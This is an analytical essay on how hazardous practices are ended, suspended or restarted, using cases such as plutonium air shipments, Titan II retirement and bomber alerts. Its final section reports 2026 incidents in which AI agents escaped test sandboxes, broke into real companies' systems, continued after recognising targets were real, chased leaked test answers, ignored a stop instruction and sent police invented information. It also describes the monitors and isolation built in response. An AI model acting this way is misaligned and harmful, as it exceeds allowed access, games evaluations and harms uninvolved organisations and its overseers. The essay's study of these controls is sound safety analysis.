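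Stopping at once works best when a substitute is already in use. Strategic Air Command took hydrogen bombs off its airborne alert the day after the Thule crash, when hundreds of missiles were already in silos. Ending a practice in stages makes more sense when the substitute cannot yet do the whole job, or when dismantling the equipment is itself dangerous. A conditional ban suits a useful practice with one fault that engineers might be able to fix.

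### A ban on flying plutonium

American companies and laboratories had been sending plutonium by air for about 25 years when a court refused to halt the flights in 1975. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1975), the court thought that a container was very unlikely to rupture after a crash and that plutonium was less vulnerable in the air than on the ground.

Congress stopped most civilian flights carrying plutonium. Representative James Scheuer introduced the ban in June 1975, citing crashes of military aircraft that had scattered plutonium from nuclear weapons. But his amendment exempted weapon shipments and restricted civilian ones, even though no civilian crash on record had dispersed plutonium, as *An analysis of the background and development of regulations* points out.

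U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-79* (1975) took effect on 9 August and forbade the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear material, to license air shipments of plutonium except in medical devices for individual patients. The ban would last until the Commission certified to Congress that a container had passed tests equivalent to "the crash and explosion of a high-flying aircraft". On 15 August the Commission ordered its licensees to stop such shipments.

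The law did not say how fast the aircraft would be going or what it would hit, so the Commission had to turn the phrase into tests. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Qualification Criteria to Certify a Package for Air Transport of Plutonium* (1978) put the same package through six of them in a row:

1. It hits an unyielding surface at 422 feet a second, or 288 miles an hour, in the position likely to do most damage.
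2. A press squeezes it between a steel plate and a two-inch-wide steel bar with a force of 70,000 pounds.
3. A 500-pound weight ending in a steel spike falls on it from ten feet.
4. A heavy length of angled steel falls on it end-first from 150 feet, then does so again after the testers turn the package.
5. It sits in burning aviation fuel for an hour.
6. It lies under water for eight hours.

Afterwards, the inner vessel must be unbroken and may leak no more than a small, fixed amount of plutonium in a week. Radiation three feet away must not exceed one rem an hour, and the plutonium must be unable to start a chain reaction. A separate test applies the water pressure found about 1,350 feet under the sea.

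Sandia developed the PAT-1 container to pass these tests. It weighed about 500 pounds and carried at most 2 kilograms of plutonium oxide in a stainless steel vessel. A thick casing of redwood, which resists fire and absorbs energy as it is crushed, surrounded the vessel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Plutonium Air Transportable Package, Model PAT-1* (1978) describes how five specimens went through the sequence, each striking the surface in a different position at 442 to 466 feet a second.

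Five passes in five trials rule out only a failure rate above about 45 percent, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The harshness and cumulative effect of the tests are better evidence, because few real crashes would crush, pierce, slash, burn and soak the same package so severely.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission certified the PAT-1 package on 4 August 1978, almost exactly three years after the ban began. Its *Cessation of Plutonium Shipments By Air Except In NRC Approved Containers* (1978) replaced the order to stop with an order to use only packages the Commission had approved for air transport.

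### Who decides that a condition has been met

Congress kept control of the condition but let the Commission decide what it meant. The Commission designed its tests to make survival almost certain in accidents during take-off, landing and ground operations, which are the most common and most likely to happen in a city. For high-speed crashes, it claimed only a high degree of protection. A reader of the law could fairly have expected more, since an aircraft that crashes from high altitude usually hits the ground at high speed.

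The Commission also paid Sandia to develop the container, wrote the tests and judged the result. It completed the test criteria in December 1977 and its safety report on the container two months later, so the criteria and the design were probably developed at the same time. That arrangement makes it easy to set a standard that the available design happens to meet. The main protection against this was review by two outside groups, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards and a board of the National Academy of Sciences, which endorsed both the criteria and the design.

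In general, the people who want to resume a practice should not be the only ones who decide whether it resumes. The evidence for resuming it should address the reason it was stopped, and someone should set the passing standard before anyone knows which designs will meet it. Staff and equipment should also be checked before a restart, because both may have deteriorated during the stop.

The condition made air shipment much more expensive. Eisenberg (1980), in *Value/Impact Statement for Proposed Amendments to 10 CFR Part 71*, estimated that a package that cost $100–300 before the ban would now cost about $3,500. Carriers quoted $900–7,000 to ship one, up from $200–300. Developing a different certified package would cost an estimated $2–3 million.

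The ban covered plutonium "in any form", including laboratory samples too small to cause a disaster. Eisenberg, who worked for the Commission, sensibly recommended letting small quantities fly in ordinary packages. Congress wrote the ban as a temporary measure, but it became a permanent limit on how people may fly plutonium. *Air transport of plutonium*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, still contained both the restriction and an exception for small quantities in February 2026.

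It is less clear whether the limit is worth its cost. The Commission judged the overall risk of flying plutonium very small because shipments were few and severe crashes were rare, but the law did not allow it to certify a container on those grounds. An expected-cost calculation might well have supported keeping the old packages. The ban is easier to defend as a rule for preventing a severe and irreversible loss, given that engineers were able to meet its condition in three years.

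### When the condition is too hard to meet

In December 1987 Congress set stricter conditions for flying plutonium between two foreign countries through American airspace, as Japan wanted to do to bring plutonium home from Europe. The law, known as the Murkowski Amendment, required testers to drop the container from cruising altitude. They also had to crash a cargo aircraft full of containers, unless the Commission found, after consulting an independent panel, that its other tests were more severe than the worst possible accident.

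In *Air Transport of Plutonium Under the Murkowski Amendment*, Stello (1988) told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that "worst case" meant the worst crash on record. Impact speeds could be two to three times those in the 1978 criteria. Since energy rises with the square of speed, a container would have to absorb four to nine times as much energy. The commission later used the December 1987 crash of PSA Flight 1771, an American airliner, as its model for the impact. Its staff still thought the 1978 tests protected the public adequately.

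In October 1988 Japan had no candidate container that met even the 1975 law. That month a revised agreement with the United States took effect, allowing the plutonium to go by sea. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988), members of Congress had urged the government to reverse its decision because ships were thought easier to hijack or attack than aircraft.

The sea route came into use. According to the GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1993), the *Akatsuki Maru* completed a two-month voyage from France to Japan in January 1993, carrying 1.7 tons of plutonium oxide under armed escort. The same cargo would have filled roughly 800 PAT-1 packages weighing about 180 tonnes in total, so it would have been hard to replace the ship with aircraft even with a certified container.

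A condition that nobody can meet at a reasonable price has the same effect as ending the practice permanently. The people who set it should therefore count the risk of whatever replaces the practice, as they would for a permanent ending. In this case, that meant comparing the risk of a crash with the risk of a hijacking.

### Retiring the Titan II in stages

The Titan II was a liquid-fueled American intercontinental missile with a nine-megaton warhead. The Air Force built 54 silos for it in Arizona, Kansas and Arkansas. According to the Titan Missile Museum's *Titan II History*, the Air Force planned to use the missile for ten years, but upgrades kept it in service for more than twice that long.

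The programme had two disasters in Arkansas. In August 1965, a fire killed 53 civilian workers who were modifying a silo. In September 1980, a technician working on a missile near Damascus dropped a socket, which punctured a fuel tank, and the missile exploded. The warhead landed outside the silo without detonating.

The government announced the missile's retirement a year later. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missiles* dates the announcement to 24 September 1981 and lists safety, cost and changing nuclear strategy among the reasons. According to the museum, President Reagan announced it in October as part of a wider plan that also introduced the new MX missile.

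Carrying out the decision took more than five years. Deactivation began in 1982. Wiley recounts in *Photos* that all 18 missiles around Tucson, Arizona, were off alert by May 1984. The last missile came off alert in Arkansas on 5 May 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987), although Little Rock Air Force Base says its crews had removed the last one on 23 February. Army engineers were due to destroy the last silo that November.

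A rough calculation gives an idea of the risk during those years. The 54 missiles had stood in their silos for about 17 years, or some 920 missile-years, when one exploded at Damascus. Suppose the Air Force removed the missiles at a steady pace from mid-1982.

| Plan after September 1981 | Missile-years still to run | Chance of another explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all 54 at once | 0 | 0% |
| Remove them steadily until May 1987 | 170 | 17% |
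| Keep all 54 until May 1987, then remove them | 300 | 28% |

The 17 percent estimate is based on only one explosion, so the true figure could be anywhere from under 1 percent to over 60 percent. The missiles were also getting older, and removing them brought crews into contact with fuel and heavy equipment. The 1965 fire, which killed far more people than the explosion at Damascus, happened during work on a silo. Counting it as a second accident would raise the estimated chance of another disaster under the steady plan to about 31 percent.

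No other missile exploded, but a one in six chance was a lot to accept for a weapon the United States had already decided it could do without. The Titans made up only about a twentieth of its land-based missiles, so taking them off alert sooner would still have left it with a large force. Planners may have wanted the Titan's unusually large warhead until the MX arrived. They may also have lacked the crews to empty 54 silos quickly and safely.

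A staged ending should start with the most dangerous units, unless they are also the hardest to do without. The people in charge can make the remaining units safer in the meantime, for example by draining their fuel, and set a date for each stage. Without dates, a delay in introducing the substitute can keep the old practice going indefinitely.

### Twenty-six years after Bhopal

Such a delay happened at Institute, West Virginia, where a Union Carbide plant had made and stored methyl isocyanate for carbamate pesticides since 1966. After the Bhopal leak in 1984, the plant kept its stock, added safeguards, and went on making methyl isocyanate for longer than it had before the leak.

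By 2008 the German company Bayer owned the pesticide operation. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) describes a 6,700-gallon above-ground tank behind a steel blast mat, which shielded the tank from debris when an explosion occurred about 70 feet away in August 2008. ISHN's *CSB seeks comment on National Academy of Sciences study* gives the tank's capacity as 37,000 pounds.

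But the mat did not cover everything. According to the National Research Council, federal investigators found that debris could have struck a vent pipe on a relief valve and released the chemical. They also found weaknesses in the plant's emergency response. An owner who looked only at the intact tank would have concluded that the improvement was enough.

Bayer then cut its stock of methyl isocyanate, and Congress provided $600,000 for an independent study of the alternatives and their cost. In 2010 Bayer identified four other ways to make the chemical: the DuPont, cyanate, diphenylcarbonate and Enichem processes. Bayer drew partly on evaluations by the site's earlier owners, according to the National Research Council, so at least some of these options had been available for years.

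All four processes would have produced methyl isocyanate. They could still be useful, because a plant that uses the chemical as fast as it makes it doesn't need a large tank. But the purpose was to make pesticides, and a list of ways to make one ingredient leaves out pesticides that don't need it. The Council's committee had a wider task and also examined analyses of other ways to produce the pesticides themselves.

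The committee concluded that Bayer had tried to reduce the risk but had left out some elements of inherently safer design, according to Safety+Health's *Report examines methyl isocyanate risk*. The committee recommended making assessments of inherently safer design a formal part of the company's safety management and training. Bayer had already stopped making methyl isocyanate at Institute when the report appeared in 2012, so the most thorough public review of the alternatives came too late to affect the choice and about 27 years after it would have been most useful.

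The delay may have seemed reasonable each year. If the safeguards had kept the chance of a large release to one in 1,000 a year, the risk of keeping the tank for another year would have looked small next to the trouble of rebuilding a process. Over 26 years, though, that chance adds up to about 2.6 percent. An owner who makes a practice safer while looking for a substitute should set a date when the practice will stop unless someone makes the case for it again.

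### How a practice comes back by mistake

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear cruise missiles under one wing. The missiles should have carried inert payloads. Airborne alert had ended 39 years earlier, and nobody had decided to fly nuclear weapons on a bomber again.

Four groups should have checked the payloads before take-off but did not follow the procedures, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. The bomber's crew had the last chance to notice, but an officer looked at only one of the two missile pylons, the one with the inert payloads. After landing, the aircraft sat at Barksdale for nine hours before a ground crew discovered what it was carrying.

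The four checks probably failed together, as the safeguards at Buncefield did. Everyone may well have assumed the missiles were inert because earlier ones always had been, and each group may also have relied on the others to check.

General Larry Welch, who led a Defense Department inquiry, put some of the blame on inspections. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*, he told the Senate that their scope had narrowed over the years until they no longer showed whether units were ready for operations. Ending the alerts may also have contributed, because crews who no longer load live weapons every day have less practice handling them and less reason to expect a weapon to be live.

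The Air Force responded with new procedures. Its civilian head and its chief of staff resigned in June 2008 over this and other incidents, according to The Black Vault, an archive of government documents. That October the Air Force announced a new organisation, Global Strike Command, which would control all its nuclear bombers and missiles. A review three and a half years after the flight found progress but also serious remaining problems, Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board*.

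Most of these remedies are administrative, so they will weaken as attention moves elsewhere. The 1968 order had the same limitation, because it left the aircraft able to carry live weapons. Storing live and inert missiles in separate buildings, or fitting inert ones with a connector that live ones lack, would make a mix-up harder even for a crew that skipped its checks.

### How a practice comes back under another name

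A ban usually names a particular activity, so people can do something similar without being dishonest. The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility's *Inadequacy of the IAEA's…* describes how British Nuclear Fuels flew plutonium from Britain to continental Europe as finished reactor fuel, in packages less crash-resistant than American rules required for pure plutonium oxide.

The company reasoned that solid fuel would release little radioactivity even if a crash destroyed the package. That is plausible, because hard pellets disperse less easily than powder, but nobody had measured how much protection the fuel would give in a crash. American law did not apply to these flights, so no ban had failed. But the flights show how a change in the cargo's form can make a crash-proof container seem unnecessary before anyone has tested the claim.

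The 1975 ban avoided this problem by covering plutonium in any form, although it also covered harmless samples. It is usually better to start with a broad ban and add exceptions, as the Commission did, than to start with a narrow ban and extend it to each new variant. With a broad ban, someone has to argue openly for each exception.

### Bombers on alert, and the return of a purpose

A practice may also come back because people want it again. President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off ground alert in September 1991, as the Cold War was ending. His decision followed a change in the threat, not an accident, so it could lose its justification if the threat returned.

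Many American planners think that threat has grown since. In October 2023 a commission Congress had set up to review nuclear strategy recommended preparing to put part of the future bomber fleet back on continuous alert, but no president has ordered this.

New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The Air Force then said it was ready to restore nuclear capability to the 30 B-52s, out of 76, that it had converted to carry only conventional weapons, according to Dir.bg's *САЩ обмислят пълна ядрена способност на всички B-52*, a Bulgarian news report. Congress has permitted the change but has not required it or set a budget or timetable.

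The conversion was never hard to undo. Trud's *САЩ увеличават с 65% основния си флот от бомбардировачи с ядрено оръжие*, another Bulgarian report, describes how technicians removed a switch, a connection box and some cable connectors, fitted a plate where the switch had been, and sealed the loose cables. Its headline presents the expansion of the nuclear bomber fleet as already under way, which goes further than the Air Force's statement.

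Restoring the wiring would increase the number of bombers a president could put on alert, but would not itself put any there. Anyone who wants ground alert to stay ended should watch for live weapons loaded on parked aircraft and crews living beside the runway, and ask what the bombers would add to the missiles already on alert. The accidents in Morocco and Indiana are still relevant to whether ground alert should resume, although modern warheads are much less likely to scatter plutonium in a fire.

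### Telling an ending from a suspension

Outsiders often have to judge an ending without access to the people who ordered it. Four signs are particularly useful, and the main cases differ on them.

| | Equipment | Who could restart it | Substitute | Published restart conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium flights, 1975 | Aircraft still available | The Commission, once it had certified a container to Congress | Surface transport | Yes, in the law |
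| Titan II, 1987 | Missiles removed and silos destroyed | Nobody, without building it again | Other missiles already in service | None |
| Bomber ground alert, 1991 | Bombers and weapons kept | The president, by an order | Missiles in silos and submarines | None |

Removing the equipment is the strongest sign that a practice has ended for good, because it makes a restart slow, expensive and hard to hide. The Air Force kept the Titan missiles, storing those from Arkansas for launching satellites, but they could not go back on alert without silos. Idle equipment that still has a maintenance budget and a trained crew suggests that the practice may resume, even if its end has been announced.

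Permanent removal causes problems if ending the practice turns out to be a mistake, as the polio campaign found with type 2 vaccine. An organisation may therefore have a good reason to keep equipment for a while. It can show that the reason is genuine by saying what would lead it to restart the practice, and when it will dispose of the equipment if that doesn't happen.

It is harder to tell whether someone still has the authority to restart a practice than whether the equipment for it remains. A ban set by law usually takes longer to reverse than one set by an order, and a law is repealed in public. Managers who say they have "no plans" to resume the practice still have the authority to do so. It is most useful to ask whether the person who could restart the practice also benefits from it.

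A substitute helps keep a practice ended only if it already meets full demand. If it is still a plan or a trial, those in charge will be under pressure to resume the practice as soon as the service runs short. Publishing the conditions for a restart lets outsiders check whether they have been met, though it does not make a suspension permanent. When the equipment is intact and nobody has published any conditions, as with ground alert, the owner can resume the practice whenever it seems worthwhile.

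Some practices are hard to monitor even with all this information. In October 2026 people tracked B-52s flying north from Minot into Canada during an annual nuclear exercise. International Business Times UK's *US Forces Rehearse Nuclear Crisis Response With E-6B 'Doomsday Planes'* points out that flight-tracking data cannot show what weapons, if any, a bomber is carrying. An outsider can count the flights, but confirming that the bombers are unarmed takes an inspector whom the owner allows to examine them.

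## AI training and testing with live internet access in 2026

In the first half of 2026, the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their training and tests in environments connected to real websites and computers. Their models used these connections to break into other organisations' systems. By late October, OpenAI had stopped giving its most capable models live internet access during training, and Anthropic had removed it from its internal tests.

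A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, often over many steps. In reinforcement learning, a company has a model attempt tasks many times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Companies usually run these tasks and capability tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the agent can affect.

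### What the connection was for

Agents often need extra software to finish a task. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some of its sandboxes had no internet access but could fetch software through a connected service on OpenAI's network. Testers also want realistic conditions. OpenAI says that in July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, turned on live internet access for a hacking test so that agents could download tools and work more like a human attacker. Companies sell agents that browse websites and use applications, so the models have to practise on something like the web.

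Each use of live internet access has a different substitute. A company can copy software into an internal store in advance, and agents can practise browsing on saved pages. Live access is harder to replace in realistic hacking tests, because a human attacker can search the whole internet for tools and information, while a practice network holds only what its builders put there.

A description of this practice has to cover any path from a model's environment to outside computers, including indirect paths through the company's own services. Ending only the tests in which someone had deliberately switched on the internet would not have prevented the worst accidents of 2026, because the staff thought the connection was closed.

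### Seven incidents

Four of the incidents happened in tests of Anthropic's models. In a capture-the-flag test, a model has to break into a computer on a practice network and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three such tests in which the model was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. The test environment did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided it.

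In the most serious case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into that company's systems in four separate runs and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. In all four runs it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

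Anthropic disclosed a fourth case on 9 September. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had reached outside systems in January, again through a connection left open by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company did not discover this until August.

OpenAI's July accident was different because the agents escaped a closed environment. They exploited previously unknown software flaws, exchanged messages through unapproved channels, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were looking for answers to a hacking test. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and that 93 percent of the problems the agents discussed with one another came from that group. Most of the agents already had the right answer but continued because they wrongly expected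 the scoring program to check how they had found it.

In its test, AISI deliberately gave models internet access, and the prompt named systems that were out of bounds. The institute still identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope. Two involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved another laboratory's models. AISI found no real-world harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. The seventh incident, at OpenAI in September, came after both companies had added safeguards.

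| Incident | How the connection came about | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January | Left open by mistake | A model reached outside systems |
| Anthropic, April or later (three incidents) | Left open by mistake | Models broke into three organisations' systems |
| OpenAI, July | Agents exploited unknown software flaws | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| AISI, July | Testers switched it on | 19 events outside the agreed scope |
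| OpenAI, September | A model exploited a configuration error | The model consulted a public chatbot |

Five of the seven incidents began with a configuration error. The case for making the practice safer is therefore stronger than it was for the armed bombers, whose five crashes each had a different cause. A reliable check that the connection is closed might have prevented most of the five, but it would not have prevented OpenAI's July accident, in which the agents broke through a barrier the company had tested.

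The table also leaves out many smaller events. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to CNA's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. People deciding about this practice therefore had more than a handful of cases from which to estimate the chance of an accident, but they were uncertain how bad the worst one could be.

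### A repair that failed within days

OpenAI had a chance to stop the July accident in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an unapproved message channel and gaining internet access it should not have had. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out the service that supplied their software. The security team opened an incident the next day, blocked a route it knew about, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. OpenAI then resumed its hacking tests.

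By 8 July, agents had regained internet access through another route. They first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents' activity, and the next day OpenAI connected that activity to the break-in.

The people who led the repair did not know what the other team had seen in May, so they did not realise that agents were getting out of their sandboxes and working together. They fixed one weakness in a service but left it connecting the sandboxes to the internet. They could have removed that path by filling an internal store with approved software and then cutting the service's outside connection. This would have taken more work, and agents might still have found another path.

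### Anthropic's improvements

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began reviewing old transcripts and found signs of internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. By 31 August it had resumed both internal and external tests with several more:

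- Tests run by default in a hardened sandbox that can connect only to the model itself, and staff verify this before each test begins.
- A monitoring program watches for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.
- Before a test, the evaluators ask the model to look for a way out of the sandbox, under close supervision and with no internet connection.
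- Evaluators confirm that each problem can be solved, since agents faced with an impossible task tend to look for other ways to complete it.
- The prompt states which systems the model may and may not touch.

Isolation and automatic blocking are engineering controls, which work without anyone having to remember them. The other measures depend on people, including those at outside firms, following a procedure before every test. Anthropic also left an exception for tests that need the internet. In those cases, it would work out with the evaluator whether they could reliably detect and stop a model that went too far.

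It would be hard to prove that these measures are enough. The July review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and six of them led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 runs would have about a 96 percent chance of producing no break-ins. By the rule of three, showing that the rate had fallen below one in a million would take about three million runs without a break-in, about 21 times as many runs as Anthropic reviewed. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, although four of the six came from one unlucky choice of company name, and that the next model will behave like the last one.

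Developers can also try to make models less inclined to break rules. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks, which a model can complete only or more easily by cheating, contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 such tasks and then put it in simulated hacking exercises, where the model attacked simulated outside companies. Several released Claude models did not misbehave as much in the same exercises.

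This is good evidence that training can cause the problem, but not that Anthropic has removed it. In April the company had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for repair. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

### Why Anthropic went further in October

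On 9 October Anthropic reported more cases, which it had found by looking beyond its cybersecurity tests. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes several. One model encountered an error in a university's online analysis tool and then ran commands on the university's server. Another submitted an online form despite being told to stop before submitting it. A third sent the police a tip containing invented information, but a spam filter caught it.

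Anthropic said that these cases had done little harm and were much less severe than the earlier ones. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that it nevertheless responded more strongly, cutting live web access for its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The company moved some public tests offline and dropped others.

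The company's stronger response to the milder October accidents makes sense. In July the models were not supposed to have internet access, so the obvious remedy was to enforce that rule. Many of the October cases came from tests that used the web on purpose, a practice the company could end. The October cases also showed that the problem extended beyond hacking tests, in which a model has instructions to attack something.

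Anthropic says its updated blocking tools stopped every reported case in testing. This test is necessary but weak, because engineers who know what happened can build a tool to catch it. A better test would use incidents the tools' designers had never seen.

The October decision covers internal evaluations. According to Southern, some of the cases arose while Anthropic's staff were using Claude. The company has said it will keep reviewing that use and its training environments. An agent doing office work on the live web can cause the same kind of accident as one being tested, so the risk remains wherever that work continues.

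### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI first responded to the Hugging Face accident by pausing research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then resumed them one by one. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published by OpenAI on 18 August, describes a separate two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models the company intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold. The company also slowed down because of early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have a critical level of hacking ability.

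The new safeguards included stronger sandboxes and a network designed so that breaking into one service would not by itself give a model internet access. Automated monitors now examined models' actions and, where possible, their written reasoning. Staff were expected to pause a run if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

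OpenAI calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. But it had used lessons from the accident to make the monitors better at recognising that kind of behaviour, so the estimate probably overstates how well they work.

In September, a model that was stuck on a search task during training exploited a configuration error, gained limited internet access and consulted a public chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, according to Infobae's Spanish-language news report *OpenAI dejará de entrenar su IA con acceso a internet* (2026). Detection was much faster than in July, when the alert came eight days after the first intrusion at Hugging Face.

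The Israeli news report *OpenAI עצרה אימונים לאחר שסוכן AI 'ברח' מהמעבדה* (Srugim) says that a person began examining the alert about three minutes after detection, but the automatic mechanism for halting the run did not work. Someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after detection. If the alert was serious enough for the 30-minute rule to apply, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

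Reports differ on when this happened. CNA carried a wire report dating it to 2 September, but OpenAI's own statement of 23 October, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives 20 September. The 20 September date also fits the length of the pause, since OpenAI resumed training eleven days later, on 1 October.

According to OpenAI, it had already removed live internet access from frontier training and built an offline replacement before the September incident, in which the model found a way out of that replacement. The incident was therefore a failure to enforce the end of live access, and OpenAI responded by strengthening the barrier around the offline replacement. Some news reports instead present the incident as the reason OpenAI took its training offline.

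### An ending that needs guarding

Taking a model offline gives a weaker guarantee than removing the bombs from the airborne alert aircraft did, because the computers that run the training still depend on services with outside connections. A capable agent may look for a way through those services to the internet.

Before restarting, OpenAI had its most capable hacking models attack its research systems. The models tried to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, or communicate with agents they should have been isolated from. After July, the company had kept some connections for performance measurements, activity logs and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI found flaws in nearly all of these connections that gave the models limited internet access. The models also escaped from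 the virtual machines meant to contain them.

OpenAI fixed these flaws and reported some to the makers of the software. It says its agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while evading the monitors. So the barrier still relies partly on someone stopping a run after a monitor raises an alarm, which is the step that failed on 20 September.

Infobae reports that the number of new flaws fell considerably during the exercise. This is encouraging, but attackers usually find the easiest flaws first, and the test could reveal only what these attackers were able to find. OpenAI warned that more capable models might find weaknesses it does not yet know about. It has reserved computing power to continue the attacks and now uses the results when deciding whether a training run can go ahead. Both steps are sensible because each new model makes the earlier results less informative.

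### What working offline costs

OpenAI's substitute for the live web is a large collection of indexed and saved pages. Agents can search it, browse and use applications without contacting a real server. Infobae reports that all of the company's reinforcement learning now uses it, which is the best evidence that ending live access is workable.

A stricter version would disconnect the data centres themselves. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that this would in effect mean moving research teams into the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted whether the safety benefit would justify the burden for one company acting alone. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek news report, includes his argument and that of an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who pointed out that thousands of researchers build, change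 and test training environments, which need many different tools and resources.

OpenAI avoided much of this burden by cutting off internet access for its models rather than its buildings. This left some services with outside connections, and OpenAI's own tests found flaws in nearly all of them. Adler's point about acting alone also became somewhat weaker once Anthropic had restricted access too, although these are only two of the companies in the industry.

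A closed environment still needs monitors, so ending live access doesn't save the expense of monitoring. It also means that someone must keep a saved copy of the web up to date, and that models may learn less from the copy than they would from the live web. OpenAI regards that loss as small. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports the company's view that live access isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation". Nobody outside OpenAI can check that yet, but the company sells web-browsing agents, so it has a strong reason to notice if their training gets worse.

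### Whether offline tests are realistic enough

The choice is harder for testing than for training. If a model is first used on the live web after its release, customers and website owners will discover its mistakes. The substitute risk then falls on people who have less expertise than the testers and may not know they are taking part in a trial.

Some evidence supports this worry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways its pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the company concluded that tests are more useful when they resemble the settings and timescales of actual use. That conclusion concerns long tasks as much as the internet, so it only partly supports live testing. Still,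 a saved copy of a website may not respond to a form or a payment as the original would, and several of Anthropic's October cases involved details of this kind.

Mythos 5 at one point reasoned correctly that publishing its package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Offline training might also make this mistake more likely, because the model would have practised only on copies. This effect is speculative, but companies could test for it by giving models offline tasks with signs that a target is real and checking whether they stop.

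The worry about customers is weaker for hacking than for everyday mistakes, because testers switch off many safeguards to measure what a model can do, while customers get the model with those safeguards on. Anthropic says its normal protections would have blocked the behaviour in its July incidents. OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold in its ordinary ChatGPT setup. But these protections may not stop a model from submitting the wrong form, as Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models in the October cases, did.

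Live tests have also harmed companies that had not agreed to take part. The models broke into their systems, and two of the companies learned of it only when Anthropic told them. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, Alspach reports that security experts think the models best at hacking may now need fully isolated test environments, because ordinary network restrictions no longer contain them.

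Companies should probably add a limited live stage between offline tests and release. They could run a small number of tasks on websites whose owners have agreed, with the normal safeguards on and a person ready to stop each run. Training takes many attempts and rewards whatever works, so moving it offline removes much of the danger. A final check needs far fewer attempts, and it would find at least some of the mistakes that don't show up on saved pages. Hacking tests without safeguards should stay offline, even though this makes them less realistic.

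### Who can lift the restrictions

All of these steps were suspensions rather than permanent endings. The companies lifted most of the July, August and September stops within weeks. The October restrictions are stronger because they are a ban that lasts until a condition is met.

| Step | Condition for resuming | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic stops cybersecurity tests, July | New isolation and monitoring | Review by METR planned as of 31 August |
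| OpenAI pauses training, August | Stronger isolation and monitoring | Partial review of the monitoring, with repairs unverified |
| OpenAI pauses again, 20 September | Gap closed and more attack tests | None named; OpenAI used its own agents |
| Anthropic cuts live access in internal tests, 9 October | Safeguards and monitoring shown to be reliable | None named |
| OpenAI announces offline training, 23 October | Safeguards good enough to "justify broader internet access" | None named |

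The conditions for the last two are vague. Engadget notes that OpenAI did not describe the necessary improvements, and "reliable" can mean almost anything without a number. The law that stopped plutonium flights at least specified a crash the container had to survive. Each company wrote its own condition, will judge whether it has met it, and would benefit from deciding that it has.

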